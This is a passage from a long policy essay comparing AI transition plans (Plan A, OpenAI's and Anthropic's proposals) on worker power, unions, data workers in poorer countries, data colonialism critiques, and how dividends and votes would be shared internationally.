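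Plan A tries to protect democracy without relying on workers. Under the plan, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, and all of them publish how they train their models, so none can secretly use its AI to sway elections. The AIs that eventually control the weapons would refuse to help anyone carry out a coup. If these safeguards worked, they would prevent a dictatorship, which matters more than any labor law, but they would not stop an elected government from halving the dividend. The dividend rises automatically because it is linked to computing power, but a legislature could change the formula.

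Property is harder to take away than a yearly payment, which is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's capital accounts or a well-designed wealth fund. Altman's tax would raise little from any single company at first. Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, would hand over $37.5 billion in shares in a year, or about $110 for each American. But if the fund kept its shares, after ten years it would own more than a fifth of every company that paid the tax.

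A shareholder of that size could influence layoffs, safety and the pace of development. OpenAI's description of the fund, as Gardels quotes it, covers investments and returns but not who would vote the shares. Shuler's distrust would be reasonable if the president's appointees voted them, but the fund would give citizens or workers power as well as income if they elected the trustees. Critics who dismiss the fund as a handout overlook this second possibility, which OpenAI has done little to point out.

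### Does any plan give workers a say?

Laws can give workers power over technology. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of any company with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. An employer who wants to install software that monitors staff also needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, or a ruling from an arbitration panel. None of the proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic or the AI Futures Project seems to give workers this much power.

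OpenAI's plan comes closest to giving workers a say in decisions, but employers can ignore workers' formal input. The plan includes no way to make employers act on that input, so it falls short of OpenAI's own goal that people everywhere have "real influence at work".

Anthropic's framework never mentions unions or collective bargaining. It encourages firms to decide in advance what to do with the time AI saves, instead of cutting staff by default, but it leaves that decision to the firms. The rules on how fast firms may replace workers are more substantial and could work somewhat like a veto, but the government would hold it, and only once unemployment had reached about 10 percent.

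One of Anthropic's proposals might even reduce some workers' power. It would encourage states to make licensed occupations easier to enter, and about 24 percent of American workers hold a license or certification. Anthropic cites evidence that licensing reduces employment and raises prices, so the change could well benefit the public. But electricians and nurses can ask for good pay partly because they are hard to replace, and making them easier to replace would weaken their bargaining position.

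Anthropic's stated aims are to keep the economy stable, help people adapt and share the gains. None of these strictly requires unions, so leaving them out seems to reflect Anthropic's values more than an oversight. The AFL-CIO would object that workers who depend on a company's goodwill can't count on getting any share of the gains.

Neither Alexander's account of Plan A nor the 80,000 Hours summary gives unions any role. Governments decide how fast AI improves, companies train it, and citizens receive the dividend. The summary does include whistleblower protections among the policies to pursue now, and the AFL-CIO wants the same for workers who report harm from AI. These protections would give some power to employees at AI companies, who are often the first to know when something is wrong, but they wouldn't help a truck driver whose job is about to disappear.

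Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, identifies workers' loss of power as a problem, but the plan's dividend solves only their loss of income. The plan's other safeguards are meant to protect people as voters and as users of AI. They give workers no particular influence over the decade in which nearly all of them lose their jobs.

Planners and unions sometimes meet. On July 29 and 30, 2026, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* workshop brought together 46 leaders from leading AI companies, organized labor, civil society and international organizations. They mapped two very different futures and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 in either case. This approach is sensible, but taking part in a workshop doesn't give a union the right to refuse anything.

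### How long will bargaining work?

The planners can reply that collective bargaining gives workers little power when employers hardly need them. If AI could do the same jobs for less, a strike would only give the employer a reason to switch sooner. Plan A predicts that AI will do 85 percent of all labor by 2035, according to Benzinga. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short crisis could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more tightly to jobs when people need income that doesn't depend on having a job.

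A dividend also reaches people unions do not. Anthropic cites early evidence that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find work has no employer to strike against and usually no union. Contracts that protect existing employees may make employers more reluctant to hire new ones.

This reply is strong for the late 2030s, but labor's answer is about the present. Governments and companies are making the rules now, while they still need workers, and Shuler told the National Press Club that unions would bargain and strike where lawmakers fail to act. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, take a similar view. Their vice president Peter Finn says in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) that people "get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology".

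In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast agreed to let employers mechanize the ports in return for about $29 million over five and a half years. The money paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages for the union's registered members. Far fewer people work on those docks now, but the members got a share of the savings because they negotiated while employers still needed them to load ships.

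Workers today could use the same approach to strengthen the plans. While strikes still work, workers could demand a legal right to the dividend, or elected trustees for the wealth fund, and keep these after strikes are no longer effective. This is compatible with the planners' reply.

But most workers are in a weaker position than the dockworkers were. A single union controlled the work at every port on the West Coast, while only about one American worker in ten belongs to any union today. Even a strong union like the UAW had to settle without the 32-hour week it asked for when it struck the Detroit carmakers in 2023.

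Unions may also have little time to act. The AFL-CIO holds its convention every four years, and the next is due in 2030. Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research falls before then, and in Plan A the United States and China make their deal in 2029. If those dates are even roughly right, the convention will come after the most important decisions.

### Which workers have leverage?

The workers with the most power over the AI build-out are among those who gain most from it. A strike at call centers would barely slow AI development, but companies can't build data centers without electricians and plumbers. Bomey reports that unions in these trades have partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centers.

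Other unions have more to lose. The Teamsters want to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the roads unless they carry a human safety operator. The AFL-CIO is asking state legislatures to stop employers from using AI to spy on workers, and to require human oversight when AI makes health care decisions. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell's Buffalo Co-Lab, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor".

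The AFL-CIO has had to compromise on data centers. In April, Shuler and other union leaders appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, who was seeking labor's support for a moratorium. In June, after a debate at the convention, she told Semafor she would not support one. The federation now wants data centers that have local support, pay their fair share, use water and electricity carefully and provide union jobs. This position keeps its members together but gives up one of the few ways unions could slow AI down.

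The building trades could in principle refuse to work on data centers until AI companies agreed to protect other workers. American law makes this difficult because it forbids most secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to influence the union's dispute with another. Electricians would also be risking their own jobs for people outside their union.

Workers elsewhere in the supply chain have leverage too. Semafor's interviewer mentioned that tens of thousands of Samsung workers had recently threatened to strike over AI. Samsung makes memory chips that data centers need, so a long strike could affect AI companies around the world. Shuler said that the AFL-CIO was working with unions abroad on a common approach, but that getting even its own unions to agree was a challenge.

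More power for a union doesn't always benefit everyone else. Companies that make self-driving vehicles argue that the technology should replace human drivers once it is safer, because so many people die in crashes. If it does prove safer, a rule that delays driverless trucks will lead to more deaths, even if it helps drivers. A public vote would include the people in other cars and the unemployed, who have no work to withhold. But it would leave out people in other countries, including many of the data workers who help train the systems.

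## What do critics mean when they call the plans colonial?

Much of the writing that calls AI colonial is about people like the data workers in Nairobi or Caracas, who can't vote in the countries that would carry out the plans and few of whom belong to a union. Critics can mean three things by the word: that the AI industry takes data, labor and minerals from poorer countries and keeps most of the gains, that the planners take this arrangement for granted, or that the planners have a Western idea of humanity. Proof that an outsourcing company underpays its staff supports only the first charge, so the other two, which are about the plans, need separate evidence.

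### What is data colonialism?

Historical colonialism took land, natural resources and labor. In *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, Couldry and Mejias (2024) argue that companies now take daily life, in the form of data. They describe a worker whose employer tracks and scores every movement, a child whose mistakes stay permanently in an educational platform's records, and a woman whose fitness app sells the data she enters.

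*Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias by Teresa Numerico* describes the process that critics call colonial. A company turns part of life into data and treats the data as a cheap raw material without an owner, much as colonizers treated nature and labor. It claims that only advanced technology like its own can make the data useful, then sells the result back to people, for example as an app that organizes their lives. People supply data even when they are resting or talking to friends.

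Jim Thatcher and colleagues used the term "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) use it literally. They rely on historians such as Sven Beckert, who places slavery and forced labor at the core of capitalism's history, partly because plantations supplied the cotton for the first factories. If data is a comparable resource, taking it could make a new kind of capitalism possible. This argument is partly a prediction, and it is too early to know whether data will matter as much as land did.

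Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that the present differs from historical colonialism. They say using TikTok is "obviously not" the same as being a slave on a plantation. In their account, physical violence plays a smaller role today, and power has two centers, China and the West. Companies also disrupt people's lives less visibly than an invading army did, though the long-term effects may be just as deep.

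Segura and Waisbord object that methods without brutal violence are not colonial, and prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonizers always used many methods, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. In their view, the constant feature of colonialism was a few people's claim to the whole world's resources.

This reply makes the concept very broad. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism can happen anywhere, even if its effects are worst in places shaped by historical colonialism. By their definition, a Californian whose messages help train a model is also a victim. The concept therefore does little to explain what Kenya in particular is owed under a transition plan.

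Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) deal more directly with relations between rich and poor countries in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. They study "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and look for them in five places: automated decisions, data work, the testing of unfinished systems, AI policy and development aid. They describe how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They say it meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. The Kenyan vote came after the 2016 American election, so it can't have been a test for that one, but this doesn't affect their point about weak laws.

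In *The New Empire of AI*, Rachel Adams is most concerned with inequality between countries. She examines it through the cost of building AI, a new division of labor and the dominance of English. Her last chapter sets out what governments should do, so she uses the word "empire" to argue for reform rather than for abandoning AI.

### What do data workers get?

Data work is used to make AI safer as well as to build ordinary products, because the usual ways of training a chatbot to behave well rely on human ratings.

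The best-documented case involves a safety measure. In late 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Nairobi labeled descriptions of child abuse, murder and suicide to train a filter to recognize such text. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. The contracts were worth about $200,000, or 16,000 hours at that rate, so another $2 an hour for the workers would have cost OpenAI about $32,000.

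Income can also be very irregular. In 2022, Karen Hao, who later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), and Andrea Paola Hernández reported on Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who labeled data on an online platform. Tasks appeared without warning and went to whoever claimed them first. After missing a task worth about $100 while out for a walk, Fuentes Anaya arranged her days around her computer.

Psychological injury is harder to measure than pay. In 2024 Ian Kanyanya, who headed mental health services at Nairobi's main public hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder and rated about four in five cases as severe or extremely severe. These moderators had worked for Sama too, but they checked social media posts, including some of the worst material online, and did not label training data. They were also suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta.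 The diagnoses therefore don't measure how common such injuries are among people who outline cars in photographs, but they do mean that more than a hundred people became seriously ill after working for one contractor in Nairobi.

In 2025, the rights group Equidem recorded about 60 incidents of similar harm, including panic attacks and depression, among data workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, led by Milagros Miceli, data workers investigate their own workplaces. Their reports describe short contracts, confidentiality agreements and colleagues who took drugs to get through a shift. Neither project used a random sample, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

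Rahman and Sultana spent eight months among online workers in Bangladesh and interviewed 34 people for *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (2025). Clients made workers sign confidentiality agreements, stopped them from showing finished work to new customers and sometimes threatened to sue if they claimed credit for it. Some workers used borrowed identity documents to pose as Americans. Only 15 of the 34 labeled data, while many others designed graphics or built websites, so some of these problems are part of online freelancing in general.

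Rahman and Sultana also found that people in poor communities saw this work as a prestigious technology job, and that the Bangladeshi government promotes it. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries makes a related objection in Piotrowska's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026). De Vries agrees that data workers in Kenya need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but points out that the jobs bring income where there is little other work. When Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI early, it told staff that it didn't want to expose them to such material again. Like de Vries, one of them pointed to the income, telling Time that the work had been a way to support their families.

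Most critics can accept this objection, because they want better jobs rather than none. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that data work brings economic development and flexible hours as well as very low pay. When someone takes a job, it shows only that the job is better than their alternatives, which may be terrible. The calculation for Sama suggests that OpenAI could have afforded much better terms without giving up the project. The objection does count against any remedy that simply drives the buyers away.

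### Who gains from the mines and data centers?

Hao extends the argument from labor to everything else that goes into AI. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, she objects to calling poor countries "data rich". Governments use the phrase to show that they have something to offer. She sympathizes, because a country without capital can offer little except its people, minerals and data, and she blames colonialism for the lack of capital. But she thinks countries that hand over their data to be included in discussions give rich countries even more power to set the agenda.

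Hao quotes Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. They say outsiders took their people's land and tried to sell it back, and are now doing the same with data. The station used its archive of recordings to build a speech recognition tool for the Māori language, and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Hao would like other countries to build small, specialized systems like this one instead of copying Silicon Valley.

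The figures support her picture of an unequal exchange. According to ORF America's *Grids Will Decide the Global South's AI Future*, the Global South, excluding China, has about half of the world's internet users but only about 10 percent of data center capacity. Much of its data therefore goes abroad for storage and analysis. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* finds that only 32 countries have specialized AI data centers, most of them in the Global North.

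Critics complain both that poorer countries have too few data centers and that the new ones use too much power and water. These complaints are compatible if foreign companies own the data centers and foreign customers use most of the computing. ORF Middle East's *Building AI into the energy future* lists gigawatt-scale projects in Kenya, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya's demand for electricity peaks at about 2.4 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data center at full power would need about two-fifths as much as the rest of the country does at its peak. Unless the developer pays for a new power station, households and factories will have to compete with the data center for electricity.

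In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In late 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that the comparison relied on a unit error, and estimated the true amount at about a fifth of what the residents use. Hao acknowledged the error. A fifth is still a lot in a drought, and residents had good reason to question the project, which Google later agreed to redesign. But this is a familiar kind of local planning problem, far less serious than the one implied by the original figure.

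The argument about mining is weaker, at least as a criticism of AI in particular. The Global Center on AI Governance, which Adams founded, mentions Congolese children who mine minerals for digital devices. Congo produces about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, but most of it goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to account for about 2 percent of the world's demand for copper in 2030 and about 11 percent of its demand for gallium. Nearly all refined gallium comes from China, which is hard to describe as a colony of Silicon Valley. Abuse in the mines is real, but it would continue almost unchanged if AI companies stopped buying the minerals.

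The colonial comparison can also hide choices that people in poorer countries make. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labor, argued in 2017 that careless talk of colonialism reduces formerly colonized countries to victims who cannot act or change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that many governments in the Global South, especially in Africa, are promoting AI because they need jobs for a young population with growing political influence. They also want to own more of the technology and depend less on foreign suppliers.

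Blaming only Western companies would leave out how African governments have used their own power, both against data workers and against foreign buyers. In 2024 a Kenyan appeal court allowed the moderators' case against Meta to go ahead. A few months later President William Ruto assured outsourcing companies that a change in the law would protect them from such lawsuits. Congo successfully put pressure on foreign buyers in 2025, when it stopped exporting cobalt and then set quotas, and the price more than doubled.

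Couldry and Mejias reply that their theory describes a global pattern, and that resistance to it always depends on local conditions. A stronger reply is that colonial governments also ruled through local chiefs, traders and soldiers, some of whom benefited, so having willing partners doesn't show that a bargain is fair. But a plan to protect data workers has to deal with the Kenyan government as well as OpenAI.

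### Do the planners take extraction for granted?

OpenAI is more open to this charge than the other planners because it hired some of the workers in question. In a passage Gardels quotes from its industrial policy paper, OpenAI says participation in the AI economy should depend on access to useful, affordable AI rather than the most powerful models. This treats people in poorer countries as future customers, but the workers in Nairobi already participate as suppliers, and a cheap chatbot won't raise their wages. The Wire's reviewers say the paper omits, among other things, the psychological harm to data workers. That is a gap, because OpenAI wants advanced AI to benefit everyone.

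MacAskill and Moorhouse also leave out data workers. They worry about countries that ignore environmental rules, and they could easily extend that worry to labor laws, since companies can move data work to another country faster than a factory.

Plan A limits physical growth, but the limits are very high. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a rule that lets the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so five billion would need 3.5 terawatts, about as much as all the world's power plants now produce on average. Newer chips are more efficient, but even chips ten times as efficient as the H100 would need about 70 percent of the electricity that the United States generates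 today.

All this would require mining copper, as well as metals for the magnets in 80 million robots. In the passage the review quotes, AI-run industry is confined to special economic zones where other countries can monitor it to prevent cheating. Inspectors who count robots in a zone won't necessarily ask who mined the metal or who used to live on the land. If Plan A worked as intended, robots might soon do the mining, and the danger to Congolese miners would be losing their jobs rather than working in unsafe conditions.

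Some of the language around the plan also sounds imperial. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the chip supply lies in the United States, in China or in client states that the two can keep on a tight leash. The term "client states" seems to include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make most of the advanced chips or the machines that print them. Alexander stresses that the post gives only his own opinions, so its wording is weak evidence of the six authors' views.

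Planners can object that critics are blaming them for an industry they want to restrain. The wages Sama pays have no bearing on a treaty on computer chips. Kokotajlo wants Plan A's delay partly to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that its halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. That halt would also do more than most decolonial proposals to slow the construction of giant data centers, so it would be a misreading to say the paper takes endless extraction for granted.

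Critics can answer that slowing down leaves the terms of trade unchanged. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid fighting one another over it. They promised to improve Africans' lives, but no African state took part. The agreement restrained a race between powers and was still colonial. The comparison shows that wanting to slow a race is not enough of a defense against the charge of colonialism, though it doesn't show that Plan A would turn out the same way.

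Hao also argues to the AI Now Institute that AI companies resemble empires that claimed to be civilizing the world. She says they present themselves as the "good empire" that must control AI because AI could destroy humanity in the wrong hands. Her description fits Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, although he also asks for laws that would let governments block his own company's training runs. It fits Plan A less well because that plan lets dozens of competitors catch up. The comparison also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because empires can face real threats as well as exaggerate them for their own benefit.

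### Is the plans' idea of humanity Western?

The Global Center on AI Governance objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. It says AI developers have inherited a Western view of intelligence as abstract reasoning. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, intelligence also means wisdom, reliability and responsibility toward others. In Zambia, for example, a clever person who neglects their duties to others would not count as fully intelligent. A machine that beat everyone at abstract reasoning could still be unintelligent by this standard.

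This is a weak objection to the planners' warnings, because a system that can break into computer networks and outwit the people trying to stop it is dangerous whatever anyone calls the ability. The African definition could strengthen the case for caution, since it describes a machine with great power and no sense of responsibility, which is roughly what alignment researchers fear. The center's article also mentions definitions of superintelligence that include wisdom and social skill.

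The objection has more force when planners describe what AI should aim for, because people in different societies would choose different aims. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers with survey responses from 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of about −0.7. Newer models may do better, but slowing development would not by itself correct the bias. Plan A would leave many hard moral questions to AIs, so it matters whose moral views those AIs learn from.

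Planners can also overlook who would face a danger first, because an average risk to humanity can hide large differences in who bears it. Mohamed and colleagues make this criticism of the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines that AI researchers and others drew up in 2017. The principles addressed autonomous weapons and the safety of general AI, but not the fact that people in the conflict zones of poorer countries would be the first to face such weapons.

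Plan A's treatment of land is a good example. According to *The conservation ethic in AI 2040*, the scenario puts 99 percent of the world under conservation, compared with about 18 percent today. The critic asks whether these are reserves that keep people out or places where people and nature live together. Many Africans know conservation as a reason for eviction. In the 1950s, the British colonial government moved Maasai herders out of the Serengeti to make a national park. A reader in San Francisco may see only the benefits of a wild planet. Plan A's writers may well intend people to stay, but they should state this in a plan that covers nearly all the world's land.

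Critics sometimes go further and treat concern about superintelligence as a Western preoccupation. Piotrowska contrasts conversations in Cape Town about history and power with a concern for safety that she calls "the anxieties of the designer and the proprietor". But Africans share these anxieties. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue for concern from the standpoint of poorer countries. A country with no AI industry has no control over a superintelligence built elsewhere, so it has at least as much reason to worry as the country that builds it.

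Couldry and Mejias told Numerico that reason and autonomy belong to many traditions and that the West is wrong to claim them as its own, so they would not dismiss the planners' reasoning as Western. On this view, the planners can keep their logic but need to check their conclusions with those who would live with the results and might notice, for instance, that people live in a wildlife reserve.

### What would a plan have to add?

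The simplest addition to the plans would be better conditions for data workers. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could read the contracts with labeling firms and publish what the workers earn, how long their contracts last and whether they get psychological care. This would also serve the evaluators' main purpose, because a model may learn the wrong behavior if tired or frightened people rate its answers, and workers bound by strict confidentiality agreements can't warn anybody.

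Plan A could use its robot permits to address concerns about minerals, power and water. A government that already requires a permit for each robot and traces nearly every chip could make the permit depend on where the materials came from and whether local people agreed to the mine or data center. This would add little to the cost, since the reviewer of Plan A quotes a permit price of about $200,000 per robot.

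Such rules can backfire. In 2010 the United States told companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbors. Many buyers stopped buying from the region, and a 2016 study by Dominic Parker and colleagues found that infant deaths rose in villages near the affected mines. A sensible rule would reward companies that stay and improve conditions and punish those that leave without notice.

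The largest omission is what happens when AI takes over data work. The people who rate and correct a model's answers help build systems that may replace them, and companies can drop these workers quickly. In 2024 Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya and several other countries, and many of its workers lost their income with little warning.

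Very little in the plans would help Kenyan data labelers. The first steps in Anthropic's economic framework depend on the American unemployment rate, which doesn't count job losses in Kenya. OpenAI's safety net is for people in the United States. Plan A's dividend would be much smaller for Kenyans than for Americans and doesn't start until the 2030s, and data work could disappear well before then.

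A fund for these workers would cost the companies little. Nobody knows exactly how many data workers there are, but if a million lost their jobs, a year's pay for all of them would come to about $2 billion at $170 a month, the basic salary that Time reported for Sama's most junior labelers. That is a small fraction of what Anthropic alone would pay in a year under Sam Altman's proposed tax on shares. The fund could also pay for treatment, because moderators' nightmares can continue after their contracts end.

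## Do the plans give poorer countries a say, or only a share?

Most people who would live with a superintelligence deal can't vote in the United States and had no part in choosing China's government. A plan could give their countries a share of the benefits, a say in the decisions, or both. Plan A goes into the most detail about other countries, but accounts conflict on what it offers them.

### What can other countries decide?

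In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the United States and China will at some point bring in all other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for agreeing to follow the rules, they get data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

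The scenario itself gives poorer countries somewhat more of a say. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) explains that in the current text, most of the world joins the deal before the end of 2029, forming a group called the Consortium. In one episode, a way of training AI is banned if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe, so poorer countries have votes, but the votes of powerful countries count for more.

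Plan A doesn't explain how to measure clout. Suppose clout matched each country's share of AI chips and robots, which the plan divides 35 percent to the United States, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to everyone else. The two big powers would together have 55 percent and could outvote the rest of the world whenever they agreed. When they disagreed, the United States would need a third of the other countries' votes to win and China would need two-thirds. Other countries would have influence in such a dispute, and both powers would have reason to seek their support.

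That influence would mostly belong to countries that are already strong. Hamamoto quotes a footnote in which the 45 percent goes "primarily to nuclear powers and countries with datacenters or semiconductor manufacturing". The examples are Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. India and Pakistan are in the Global South, but the list has no African or Latin American country. Kenya's vote would matter only in a near tie, so "observer" fairly describes Kenya's position but not India's.

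Plan A also leaves out ordinary procedure, such as how a country puts a question to the Consortium or what happens when the United States loses a vote. Weaker countries depend most on such rules. At the World Trade Organization, Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, challenged American restrictions on online gambling and won in 2005. The United States never fully complied, so a formal right doesn't guarantee a result, but without one Antigua could only have complained. Plan A acknowledges debate over how much structure to impose and is open to a better design. Since it aims to prevent power from concentrating, the missing procedure is a gap by its own standard.

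Some countries would take on extra risk by hosting data centers. Plan A relies on the threat of destroying computing power to make the United States and China keep their deal, so each builds new data centers where the other could easily seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the passage that puts China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, China would be expected to try to seize the American data centers, and the Americans would destroy their own machines first. Canada is rich and has a powerful ally next door, while Mongolia has about 3.5 million people, lies between China and Russia, and was chosen because it is exposed. The hosts get money, jobs and a share of the AI economy, but nothing in the passage gives them a vote on when to destroy the machines.

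Alexander's remark that the other countries aren't strictly necessary is also hard to reconcile with the plan's concern about untracked chips. The Consortium wants to account for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, about 2,800 H100 chips, worth roughly $18 million. A company of that size could operate almost anywhere, so inspectors would need permission to enter many countries. In the scenario, about 1 percent of chip sales have no traceable destination, largely because of smugglers, and a country outside the deal would be a natural place to send those chips. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes the commentator Séb Krier, who is skeptical that winning over the rest of the world would be "surprisingly easy".

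The other slowdown proposals have less to offer poorer countries. Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries, but democracies such as Ghana and Brazil have no companies at the frontier of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on American and Chinese leadership. The agreement would halt dangerous advances, so it would create no new wealth to share, and its main benefit to a poor country would be a lower risk of disaster.

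### Who gets the money?

The citizen's dividend is the largest benefit in Plan A, and how much each person gets depends heavily on who counts as a citizen. In Alexander's account, it costs $8.5 trillion a year at first and pays 340 million Americans $25,000 each. Split among the world's 8.2 billion people, the same sum would be about $1,040 each.

The current text includes payments to foreigners. According to Hamamoto, adults outside the United States would get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. Benzinga, which quoted the text in July, gave the 2035 figure as $10,000. It also reported that the American government would pay about 4 billion adults abroad, and that China is left out because it has its own AI boom. The table also shows what each person would receive if the same money were shared equally.

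| Yearly payment per adult | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, about 270 million adults | $45,000 | $1 million |
| Other countries except China, about 4 billion adults | $1,200 | $9,000 |
| Equal shares of the same total | About $4,000 | About $72,000 |
| American payment compared with the foreign one | 38 times as much | 111 times as much |

Plan A offers poor countries a large sum, even at the smaller payment of $1,200 a person each year. Paying that to 4 billion people would take $4.8 trillion a year, more than 20 times what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Each person would receive slightly more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year.

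But the gap between Americans and everyone else triples in three years, and one of the plan's own statistics makes this hard to see. A reader's comment under AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the real wealth of "the average human" rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. An average can rise that much even if most people get very little of the increase. In 2035 the average payment in the table is about $72,000, but 94 percent of recipients get $9,000.

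The authors don't defend the difference as fair. Hamamoto reports that they call it "a concession to political reality", and a commenter under *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* likewise says the foreign dividend is smaller only for plausibility. The concession is understandable, because equal shares in 2032 would cut each American's payment by about 91 percent, and few politicians would stay in office after proposing that.

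It is still odd for the plan to become realistic about how the dividend is split. Alexander explains that Plan A assumes an unusually wise and foresighted America and asks only that other countries behave believably. An America that gives up its lead in AI and lets Chinese inspectors into its data centers could presumably also accept a slightly smaller dividend. If American adults took $900,000 instead of $1 million in 2035, the $27 trillion they gave up would raise everyone else's payment from $9,000 to $15,750. Plan A could recommend this and admit, as it does with the rest of its proposals, that it probably won't happen.

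OpenAI's fund is more narrowly national. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes it as giving Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. Under Sam Altman's proposed tax, Anthropic's first payment would come to about $110 per person if divided among Americans, but less than $5 if divided among everyone in the world. A policy paper for Washington can reasonably focus on Americans, and other governments could tax AI companies too. But Kenya can't easily demand shares in a company whose offices, data centers and owners are nearly all elsewhere. To meet its stated aim of benefiting everyone, OpenAI therefore needs some arrangement for people whose governments can't collect from AI companies.

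### How much is access worth?

Plan A's other benefits may matter more than money in the long run. Because research would be public and dozens of companies would catch up, a poorer country could choose among many suppliers, and its own researchers could study how the models work. Today, a hospital in Dhaka that depends on an American model can do little if the company raises its prices or withdraws from the country.

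However, the plan opposes publishing the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without permission. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that secret projects could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion, and that terrorists could remove the safeguards and design biological weapons. These are serious reasons, and a biological attack could hit a country with few hospitals very hard. But the ban would still leave poorer countries renting AI from companies that answer to other governments.

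Renting AI is also of little use without electricity. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports the World Bank's view that poorer countries can gain from AI only if they have basics such as power, internet access, skills and capable institutions. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. Roy adds that generative AI could automate over three times as large a share of jobs in rich countries as in poorer ones. That gives poorer countries some time, but some of their workers could lose their jobs before Plan A's payments to foreigners start in 2032. The Philippines, for example, has well over a million people in call centers and similar work, much of it for foreign clients.

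Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution*, which argues for a global dividend, cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Only $1.7 trillion of that would reach the Global South excluding China, so roughly two-thirds of the world's people would get about a tenth of the gain. PwC made the forecast in 2017, before chatbots like ChatGPT, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The reason for the imbalance, that rich countries will adopt AI sooner and own more of it, has held up better.

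Late adoption leaves a country much further behind in income when growth is fast. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares the leading and lagging economies to two cyclists who pedal equally hard toward a downhill slope. The one in front reaches it first and speeds up, so the distance between them grows even though the gap in time stays the same. If rich economies grow by 2 percent a year, a country that follows the same path three years behind stays about 6 percent poorer. If they double every year, as Plan A would allow, the same three-year delay leaves it with one-eighth of their income.

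In the model's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. Each year of faster adoption is worth $42.6 trillion to them. These figures depend on AI causing an economic explosion, which many economists doubt. But Plan A assumes one, and if it is right, helping poor countries use AI early could be worth far more to them than a $1,200 payment. The plan describes in detail how to inspect a data center in a foreign country, but gives much less detail on how people there would get the power lines, training and working institutions they need to benefit from AI.

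### Is being included enough?

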